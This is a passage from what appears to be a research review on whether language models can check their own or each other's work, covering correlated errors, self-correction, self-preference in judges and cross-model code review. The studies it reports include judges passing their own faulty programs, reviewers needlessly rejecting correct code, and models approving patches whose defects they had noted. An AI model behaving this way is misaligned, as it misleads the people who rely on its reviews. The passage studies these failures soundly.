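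Models' errors also overlap when they forecast future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training did not lower the correlation. The contrast with people is less certain because the human range comes from earlier research. When an event surprises everyone, all the forecasts are wrong in the same direction, so a set of questions with more surprises will produce higher correlations for both people and models.

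### Pairing models from different developers

A common precaution in cross-model review is to choose a reviewer from a different model family, usually one made by another company. Kim and colleagues found that, on the HuggingFace questions, two models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6 points. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. These differences are small given that the average pair already agrees far more often than chance.

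Gorbett and colleagues measured the shared-error rate directly. They took 15 open models from five families, paired them in every possible way, and had them judge true and false claims from five datasets. To compare families, they used probes instead of the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a verdict on a claim from a model's internal activity.

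With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse than they should. Without those two models, mixed pairs had an advantage of about one percentage point with the first type of probe and none with the second.

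A lower correlation helps little because correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest would occur even between independent models. Gorbett and colleagues calculate that a drop in correlation of this size lowers the shared-error rate by about one percentage point. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so someone who wants a good second reviewer will learn much more by testing particular pairs than by checking who made the models.

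Accuracy made a bigger difference in the same experiment. When the researchers replaced the models' written verdicts with the first type of probe, the shared-error rate fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as strongly correlated as those in the written verdicts, so the rate fell because the probes made fewer errors. All these verdicts were on short, fixed claims, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it.

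Kohli tested a panel of nine language models as judges, drawn from seven families and including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The judges' errors were so correlated that the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

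All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. The judges gave different wrong answers on 22 of the 51, which might have alerted someone, but all gave the same wrong answer on the other 29. The panel was unanimous on 319 pairs in total, so about 9% of its unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

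Choosing judges from different families did not help much here either. The three most strongly correlated pairs of judges each came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's worth fell to 1.93 independent votes, since the best judges tended to go wrong on the same difficult items. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering also lowered it, to 1.94.

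The panel's 72.0% accuracy was practically the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. The best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on two similar datasets and on a fourth where the judges chose the better of two responses. As with Codex in the programming experiment, a team needs the right answers to know in advance which judge is best, but using a panel at least protects the team from relying entirely on a poor judge.

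The annotators often disagreed, so what counts as an error in this test is sometimes a matter of opinion. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of them gave the same answer, the panel did better but was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli also simulated human panels by drawing ten labels per pair from the annotators' answers, and estimated that these panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. That comparison favours people because it draws each label separately, so it cannot reproduce habits that two particular people share across many pairs, and because the same annotators supplied the right answers. Kohli did not test code review, where the overlap could be larger or smaller.

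### Whether better models will solve the problem

As models improve, they may share fewer mistakes even if a larger fraction of their remaining mistakes overlap. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. About 8.8% of errors get past both. If their successors each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, about 3.1% get past both. But the second reviewer now catches only 38% of the errors the first one misses, down from 56%. Fewer errors go undetected, but the second review contributes less, and its approval is weaker evidence that the first reviewer missed nothing.

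Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after controlling for company and other shared features. On Helm, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement on wrong answers was about 13.5 percentage points higher, which is six times the effect of sharing a company.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes, after an adjustment for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself. The researchers doubt that much of this trend comes from accurate models failing only on the hardest questions, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions,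 which may be a clue to its cause, though they describe this analysis as preliminary.

The study of twelve models on programming problems found the opposite. Stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, and the weakest models failed most alike. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that strong models avoid the simple mistakes, such as slow algorithms, that weak models share. Programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests, so the improvement does not extend to a model checking its own code.

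Both results may be right, because they come from different kinds of task. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and a capable model that errs may well choose the most plausible one, whereas a program can go wrong in many more ways. Nogueira and colleagues also included only a few strong models and left out the largest because of their cost.

Chen tested larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in a pool of 67 that answered 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models would have predicted only about 2%, even when the analysis used every pair. In a separate test, 18 models attempted 63 hard programming problems, five of which none of the models solved. These counts are small, however, and a mistake in an answer key or grading program would also cause every model to be marked wrong.

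Chen's comparison of question formats is a reason to be careful with all the multiple-choice results. Each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. Chen then asked 79 of the questions again without the options, and a panel of five models graded the written answers. All the models tested failed on the same ten questions. When a question has only a few options, some model in a large pool will usually pick the right one, if only by luck. A reviewer looking for an unmarked error in a program or a paper is much less likely to find it by luck.

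## Experiments in which a model reviews its own work

A model that reviews its own work may catch a slip, such as a calculation it gets wrong once and right the next time, but if a misconception led to the error, the model probably still has it during the review.

### Asking a model to look again

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested intrinsic self-correction, their term for a model revising its answer without new information. On reasoning problems, the models struggled to correct their answers and sometimes made them worse. A model that looks up a fact or runs a program gets new information, but a coding agent that runs only its own tests may just confirm its mistake.

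A second look can lower accuracy because a model may change right answers as well as wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both kinds of change in 29 openly available models. Suppose a model gets a share a of its first answers right, then repairs a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share h of the right ones. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · r − a · h

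| | Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B on reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right (a) | 17% | 89% |
| Wrong answers repaired (r) | 35% | 35% |
| Right answers spoiled (h) | 19% | 5% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers, and the larger one made far fewer of its right answers wrong. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with more than eight right answers for every wrong one. To gain from revision, it would have to be over eight times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. A model that starts at 95% accuracy would have to be over 19 times as likely. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task that Zhang examined. Even a gain doesn't prove that a model found its mistake, since a second attempt also lets it work on the problem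 for longer.

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer and do much of their checking there. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of self-correction in that working. Correction is reactive when it follows a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check, and proactive when the model questions an earlier step although no error has surfaced. The reasoning models consistently corrected themselves proactively, which ordinary models almost never did. The counts include only cases where the model reached the right answer, so they do not show what share of hidden errors proactive correction catches.

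Reasoning models can also reach the right answer without correcting an error in their working. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted mistakes in the working of models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. On school mathematics, the models left the planted mistake in the text but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They explicitly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. Leaving the mistake in place is acceptable if only the answer matters, but not if someone will rely on the working.

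A later review has fewer errors left to find when a model has already checked its answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, one of the models in Zhang's study, got 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems right at the first attempt. When it revised its answers, it corrected 27 wrong ones but changed 31 correct ones to wrong ones. However, its reasoning often hit a length limit, and it might have done better without one.

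### The same error in two places

A model that leaves its own error uncorrected may be unable to recognise the error, or it may be able to but fail to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own answer, which the model then continues, or in a user's message, to which the model replies. For example, if the model's own answer says that 1 + 1 is 3, the model may stop there without correcting the error, but if a user says so, the model explains that the answer is 2.

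Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot, which is a narrower use of the term than a kind of error that a reviewer systematically misses:

blind spot = 1 − (share right after an error in its own answer) / (share right after the same error in a user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means the model recovers equally well in both versions, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own answer. The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models actually made. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

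| Model | Questions | Right after an error in a user's message | Right after an error in its own answer | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trivial | 79.7% | 13.6% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics | 65.2% | 1.9% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trivial | 68.2% | 55.9% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | School mathematics | 89.5% | 19.0% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57% |
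| Claude Sonnet 4 | School mathematics | 97.4% | 65.5% | 33% |

Experimenters cannot write the beginning of the answer for most closed models, so Tsui tested only two. The blind spot averaged 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, both now old models, across all three sets of questions.

Claude Sonnet 4 corrected almost every trivial error that came from a user, so it plainly knew the answers to the questions where it left its own error uncorrected. A second test also suggests that models can correct their own errors. Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in each model's own answer and let it continue. The word adds no mathematics, though it does hint that something is wrong. On school mathematics, the 14 models' average accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, not far below the 88.1% they reached when the error was in a user's message. "But" and "However" raised it to about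 60%. Across all the questions, "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

Tsui traces the gap to training. Developers use examples of polished answers to teach ordinary models to follow instructions, and the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "However". The typical example contains 30 such words in one large collection of text written by reasoning models, and 170 in another. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from the first collection, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Part of that reduction occurred because the model became worse at correcting users' errors on two of the three sets of questions, which shrinks the blind spot even if the model gets no better at correcting errors in its own answers. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own answers than with users' errors.

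The 64.5% comes from a benchmark in which nobody asks the model to review its work, so it is not the share of errors a model misses when asked to do so. The model has just written what looks like a finished answer, and it either continues or stops. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Every answer in the benchmark is also wrong, so a model that questioned every answer would incur no penalty for false alarms.

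The tested model had also not made most of the errors itself. Tsui therefore collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set of questions. The models could therefore recognise at least that share of their mistakes, though they had not corrected them at first. For the rest, it is unclear whether the model could not recognise the mistake or could recognise it but again failed to correct it.

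The low figure is not surprising. Planted errors include many that the model would never make, and those are easy for it to detect. Its real errors have already gone undetected once, and many come from missing or mistaken knowledge, which moving the error into a user's message does not correct.

### Whether models favour their own output

Models can also rate their own output too highly when they act as judges, which is called self-preference. The best-known early study of it is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), in which models compared summaries of news articles. As Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text.

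A preference between two summaries is partly a matter of taste, but *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a computer can check. Twelve models judged whether a text followed an instruction, such as to use no commas, or whether a program would pass a particular test. Pombal and colleagues divided each judge's false acceptance rate on its own output by its rate on the output of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

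On the instructions, the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and most were statistically indistinguishable from 1. On the programs, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 6.0 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. Combining the verdicts of five judges from different families reduced self-preference on the instructions but did not remove it.

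Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that such measurements of self-preference confuse favouritism with inability. To find undeserved self-preference, researchers look at questions where the judge's own answer was wrong. But a model that could not answer a question is also likely to be bad at judging answers to it. It may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, and it might have picked the same answer if another model had written it.

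Roytburg and colleagues correct for this with a control. The judge compares its own wrong answer with a better one, then compares another model's wrong answer to the same question with that same better answer. Only the extra support for its own answer counts as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured. The effect reversed in the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less support than comparable summaries from other models, although GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

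The remaining tenth of the self-preference varies by model, and larger models tended to have more of it. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65% probability of being the better answer, and gave other models' wrong answers about 42%. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no difference on the same questions. The objection is therefore weakest for larger models, which people are most likely to use as judges.

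Pombal and colleagues consider a related explanation for GPT-5's ratio of 20, that a strong model's rare failures are hard for any judge to spot. They grouped the programs into bands by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them, then recalculated the ratio within each band. In the three bands where GPT-5 had failures to judge, its ratio was 13.7, 14.7 and 7.4. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 7.4 in the easiest band but fell to 1.1 in the hardest. Difficulty for the average judge therefore explains some of the effect, but not most of it for GPT-5.

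The particular judge's inability to solve some problems is still a possible explanation. GPT-5's verdicts on the tests were right 97% of the time, so it could probably solve most of the problems that defeated weaker models. Where its own program was wrong, it may not have known a correct solution to compare it with. Its false acceptances would then be concentrated among its own programs even if it had no preference for them. A better comparison would have GPT-5 judge another model's program that fails the same test. Roytburg and colleagues did something close to this with older models on short programming problems. The extra support for the judge's own faulty program was about 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B, 9 for Llama-3.3-70B, and close to zero for several smaller models.

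The dispute over the cause matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on self-review. If GPT-5 passes its own faulty programs because it can't work out the right solution, the faults still get through. The model is weak as a reviewer on the same problems it got wrong as an author, so its review is not an independent check. The cause does affect the remedy, because hiding the author's name might remove favouritism but can't help a model find a solution it couldn't work out before.

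Some models underrate their own work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. They counted a choice only if the judge made it in both orders of presentation, and subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge picked a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against 42%. Eight models significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others. The result depends on how well the two scoring models recognise equal quality, but applying the same correction for self-preference to every judge would make some of them worse.

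### Hiding the author, clearing the conversation and asking again

Chae and colleagues tested how telling a model who made a piece of work affects its judgment. To remove the influence of writing style, they had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then score one another's selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. When the selections were unlabeled, the models' apparent preference for their own work disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

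They then told the judge, sometimes falsely, that a selection was its own or that it came from another language model. Compared with the other label, "your own" raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, and whether the label was true made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own. For research proposals, the label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility. Neither task has right answers, so the experiment does not measure how many errors a label would cause a reviewer to miss. But the label is easy to leave out, and a team has little reason to tell a reviewing model that the work is its own.

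Starting a new conversation removes the reasoning that led to the work and usually moves the work into a user's message, where Tsui's models were much better at correcting errors. One would therefore expect a clear improvement. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this by planting 150 errors in a total of 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts and having Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions.

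| Review by the same model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same conversation, reviewed again | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| New conversation, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| New conversation, with the work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |

On a score that combines recall and precision, a review in a new conversation was reliably better than a repeated review in the old one, though the two also differed in the language of the review. It was not reliably better than a single review in the old conversation, although the first version of Song's paper reported that it was. Song narrowed the claim after finding that the new conversation had scored highest in only one of three runs and that the records of one same-conversation run could not be trusted.

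The experiment may understate the benefit of a new conversation. Song planted the errors, so they did not come from the model's own reasoning, and a reviewer who has read a persuasive argument for a mistake may find it harder to recognize. An automatic rule matched the model's findings to the planted errors by position and shared words, so it may have missed some valid findings. Even so, the results don't suggest that a new conversation makes a model an independent reviewer of its own work. Experiments on code review have tried to determine whether a different model does better.

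Users can also ask the model to review its answer, in either conversation. The effect of "Wait" shows how much a prompt can help when the answer is wrong, but a user who knew the answer was wrong would not need the review. Zhang tested five wordings of the review request with 11 models on reading comprehension, keeping each model's first answers fixed. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, and instructions that pushed the model harder to change its answer made more right answers wrong than they corrected.

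Zhang also tried asking for a revision only when signs in the first answer, such as low confidence, suggested that it would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading comprehension, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising selectively raised it to 86%. These results are exploratory, because Zhang could not confirm for every model that the selection rule had been tested on fresh examples. The rule could also prevent helpful revisions. On questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56% to 84%, but revising selectively left it at 56%.

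## Experiments in which one model reviews another's code

Programmers increasingly use one company's coding agent to write a program and another company's to review it. If the program improves, this may be because the second agent makes different mistakes, is better at programming, or started fresh on the problem.

### Claude and Codex exchange drafts

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each write Python programs for 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems newer than either model's training data. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run code, and had to return a complete program, which could be the draft unchanged. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether the returned program was correct.

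| Author and reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

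Both reviewers improved Codex's drafts but not Claude's. Codex's reviews made Claude's drafts worse, though this result was barely statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

A reviewer of strong work can easily do more harm than good, as can a model that revises its own answers. Ten of Claude's drafts failed and 106 worked, so to fix more programs than it broke, a reviewer had to be more than ten times as likely to repair a failing draft as to break a working one. Codex was only about two and a half times as likely.

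A harmful review often replaces a working method with a new one. The new code is in effect a first draft, and nobody in this experiment reviewed it. For one problem, Claude's draft found the median of a moving window of numbers by keeping them in a sorted list. Codex rewrote the program around a heap, a structure that gives quick access to the smallest or largest item, and the new version failed the tests. When reviewing its own work, Codex deleted a check that protected the program from an unusual input. Claude broke one of its own working drafts by changing how the program handled a boundary case.

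From examples like these, Xiang and colleagues suggest that Codex tends to start over when it is unsure, while Claude tends to keep the draft's structure and repair one fault. They did not count rewrites, so this is only an impression. The instructions may also have encouraged unnecessary changes, because they called for the reviewer to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and included no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changing.

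Some of the repairs may also have had little to do with finding bugs. In one case, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the grading software from reading Codex's program. Xiang and colleagues do not say how many repairs were like this.

### Rejecting code that works

A reviewer has usually decided that something is wrong with a working program before rewriting it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured that decision separately. They gave five models a written requirement and a short program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. The test set had a correct and a faulty program for each requirement, and the models could not run either.

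The models often rejected correct programs, an error Jin and Chen call overcorrection, and did so more often when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. On the HumanEval set of programming problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when it had only to answer yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it also had to fix any program it rejected. Its false acceptances fell from 2.4% to zero, so the longer prompt made it stricter but not more accurate overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of rejecting correct programs rose much less, from 26% to 36%.

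Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these mistaken rejections by the reason the model gave. In nearly half, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that nobody had stated. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six newer models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Under the original scoring and the longest prompt, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original experiment.

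Many of the remaining rejections were justified. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed an initial check of their labels. One of the three problem sets contained 533 pairs of programs but only 91 distinct requirements, so a single wrong label could count against a reviewer several times. With corrected labels, the false alarm rate was 3.7% when the models gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. The models accepted about 1% of faulty programs with either prompt.

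These corrected rates may make the reviewers look more accurate than they are. Farrag looked for hidden defects only in supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected under the longest prompt. That search could reclassify a false alarm as a valid objection, but it could not find a defect in a program that every model had accepted. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false alarm rate by 5.4 percentage points before the correction and 2.2 after it.

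The longer prompt may still be worth using. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, 93% of their proposed fixes passed the tests. Farrag calculates that for 100 programs, ten of them faulty, the longer prompt would cause about two extra false alarms and supply about nine working fixes. Jin and Chen's warning therefore applies much less to these newer models, at least on short programs. It may still apply to others. Farrag cites Mahmud's RTLReview-Bench (2026), in which twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct hardware designs.

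Jin and Chen also propose overruling mistaken rejections by running both the original program and the reviewer's fix. The original stands if it passes the tests and the fix either fails or behaves identically. On HumanEval, this lowered the average false alarm rate from 55% to 16%. Farrag found that the released software defined the tests for another problem set but never ran them, so the results on that set are unreliable. With working tests, the method reversed 62 of 195 false alarms in the replication.

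### Accepting patches that fail stricter tests

Farrag's reviewers caught nearly every faulty program, but the programs were short and most contained a deliberately introduced bug. Errors are harder to find in code that has already passed a project's tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. After applying a stricter set of tests, SWE-ABS, and rechecking the labels, Shen and colleagues classified 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

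Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the project's files and write and run their own tests, but had no internet access.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
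| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

More effort helped all three models. Opus made almost all of its gains by medium effort, while Sonnet made most of its gains between medium and high. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without producing any reasoning first, and six of those patches were wrong. Shen and colleagues published their plan for the Opus reviews before running them, so those comparisons are stronger evidence than the ones for Sonnet and Haiku.

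Even at its best setting, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches. SWE-ABS finds that roughly one in six Django patches that passed the usual tests is wrong. If incoming patches were wrong at that rate, reviewing them with Opus at high effort would usefully raise the share of correct patches, from 83% of those submitted to 91% of those accepted.

However, some of the "wrong" patches may be acceptable. SWE-ABS derived its stricter tests from each issue's official fix, so a test can require behaviour that the issue doesn't mention. Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue required what the failing test checked. It answered yes for only six of the 55 "wrong" patches, no for 32 and unsure for 14. The other three failed no test, but for each one the researchers had found an input that the official fix handled and the patch did not.

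Opus at high effort accepted one of the six patches that lacked required behaviour, and 17 of the 32 that failed a test requiring more than the issue specified. Without those 32, it accepted eight of the remaining 23, or 35%. With so few patches left, high effort no longer has a statistically clear advantage over low effort for any of the models.

The true rate of false acceptance therefore depends on a classification that Opus made itself. If Opus wrongly believes that an issue doesn't require some behaviour, it may accept a patch without that behaviour, then classify the test that exposed the omission as too strict. People would have to classify the patches to rule this out. The reviewers did not always overlook the defect, though. In 111 of 290 acceptances of wrong patches, the model's comments described it, but the model passed the patch anyway, perhaps because it thought the defect was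 outside the request.

Familiarity with the project did not seem to help either. Given only an issue's text, Opus reproduced an average of 67% of the distinctive lines in the official fix, so it had probably seen many of the fixes in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully remembered, and 31% for those it remembered only in part. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may accept a patch because of its resemblance to the remembered fix. The issues whose fix it fully remembered may also have been harder to review.

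Shen and colleagues also compare the models by price. Haiku at high effort cost about 8% as much per review as Opus at medium effort. Haiku accepted 28 of the wrong patches and Opus accepted 26, but Haiku rejected four of the 35 correct patches, compared with two for Opus. If one patch in six were wrong, Haiku would reject slightly more correct patches than wrong ones, whereas Opus would reject nearly two wrong patches for every correct one. These ratios are rough because the test included so few correct patches.

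Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that uses a model to review code changes before developers share them, and Zhang is a member of the company. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis software, calculated the statistics and drafted the paper, which the authors then reviewed. They found none of the Claude settings strong enough to be the only barrier to faulty patches, a conclusion that does not favour their product.

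Other measurements vary widely with the task. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, models judging finished implementations were right only 53% of the time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's top five findings covered 71.9% of the known bugs in a set of pull requests, although the same kind of reviewer did worse on large internal projects. This task is easier than giving a correct verdict on a whole change, because one finding can cover a known bug even if the other four are false alarms.

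### Pairing two reviewers

Song's experiment with 150 planted errors also tested the effect of using a second reviewer from another company. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models reviewed the same 30 pieces of work as Claude, for a total of 900 review sessions.

Two Claude reviews in separate new conversations together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85 (56.7%). Song used the first run of each reviewer for this comparison, and the resulting mixed pair was among the best. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30% to 43%. The worst mixed pair found more errors than the best Claude pair, but the pairs reuse the same few reviews, so they are not independent confirmations.

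GPT-5.4 might improve the pair because it finds different errors or because it finds more of them. Song partly checked this by pairing GPT-5.4 with itself. On the 29 pieces of work for which every review succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors (52%), while the mixed pair found 82 (57%). The difference is not statistically significant. Two GPT-5.4 reviews therefore bring most of the improvement over two Claude reviews, even though both come from the same model.

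Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors, but their findings were not independent. In the first run, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Of these, 35 were found by both, compared with about 24 expected if their findings were independent. Neither model found the remaining 65 errors, about 11 more than independence predicts.

The advantage of using another company's model also came mainly from documents. On the score that combines recall and precision, every GPT and Gemini setting beat every Claude setting on documents, but Claude in a new conversation beat all of them on code. Using another company's model also didn't guarantee a good review. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest model, found only 20% of the errors with the original request and 24% without it.

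The comparison itself may be unreliable. Song has no original output for any of the Claude reviews, only files that an agent transcribed. In the one run Song excluded as untrustworthy, a script that wrote the files already contained 92% of the reported findings word for word. The automatic matching may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because it compared the words in each finding with Korean descriptions of the errors. GPT-5.4 wrote mostly in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English. The program may therefore have missed valid findings by Claude, which would make adding GPT-5.4 look more useful than it was.

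Two models from the same company often accepted the same wrong patches when reviewing Django code. Of 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, and 22 were rejected by both. Both models accepted 21, compared with about 13 if their mistakes had been independent, which gives an error correlation of about 0.57. Part of this correlation may come from the strict tests, because two reviewers who both think an issue doesn't require some behaviour that the tests check will both accept a patch without it.

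### Failed reviews that count as approvals

A second reviewer also has to receive the work and finish reading it. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, tested this in OpenTerminalAgent, a program Xu develops for running agents from several companies. When Claude or Codex finished a task, the other reviewed the answer. In 8 of 20 reviews, the reviewer raised at least one point that would have substantially improved the answer. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%.

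Codex raised such a point in six of its ten reviews of Claude, and Claude in two of its ten reviews of Codex. The two directions involved different tasks and answers, so these counts don't contradict Xiang and colleagues' finding that Claude was the more helpful reviewer. Another Claude model, Opus 5, decided which points mattered. The pilot had no same-company reviewer for comparison, so it doesn't show whether using a reviewer from a different company made any difference.

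The pilot is more informative about what can go wrong between the two agents. An early version of the software could cut off the text it sent to the reviewer and still record a completed review. In a later simulation, it accepted a favourable verdict even when only 1% of the text had arrived. Xu and Chen also found that it counted a review as complete if the reviewing program gave a verdict and then ended with an error. By then, they had collected 25 observations for a follow-up study. The software had not recorded which programs ended with errors, so they set all 25 aside and started again.

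A team that sees only the final approval cannot tell whether the reviewer read all the work. Xu and Chen's software now counts a verdict only after confirming that the reviewer received the entire text and finished normally.

### What a second model adds

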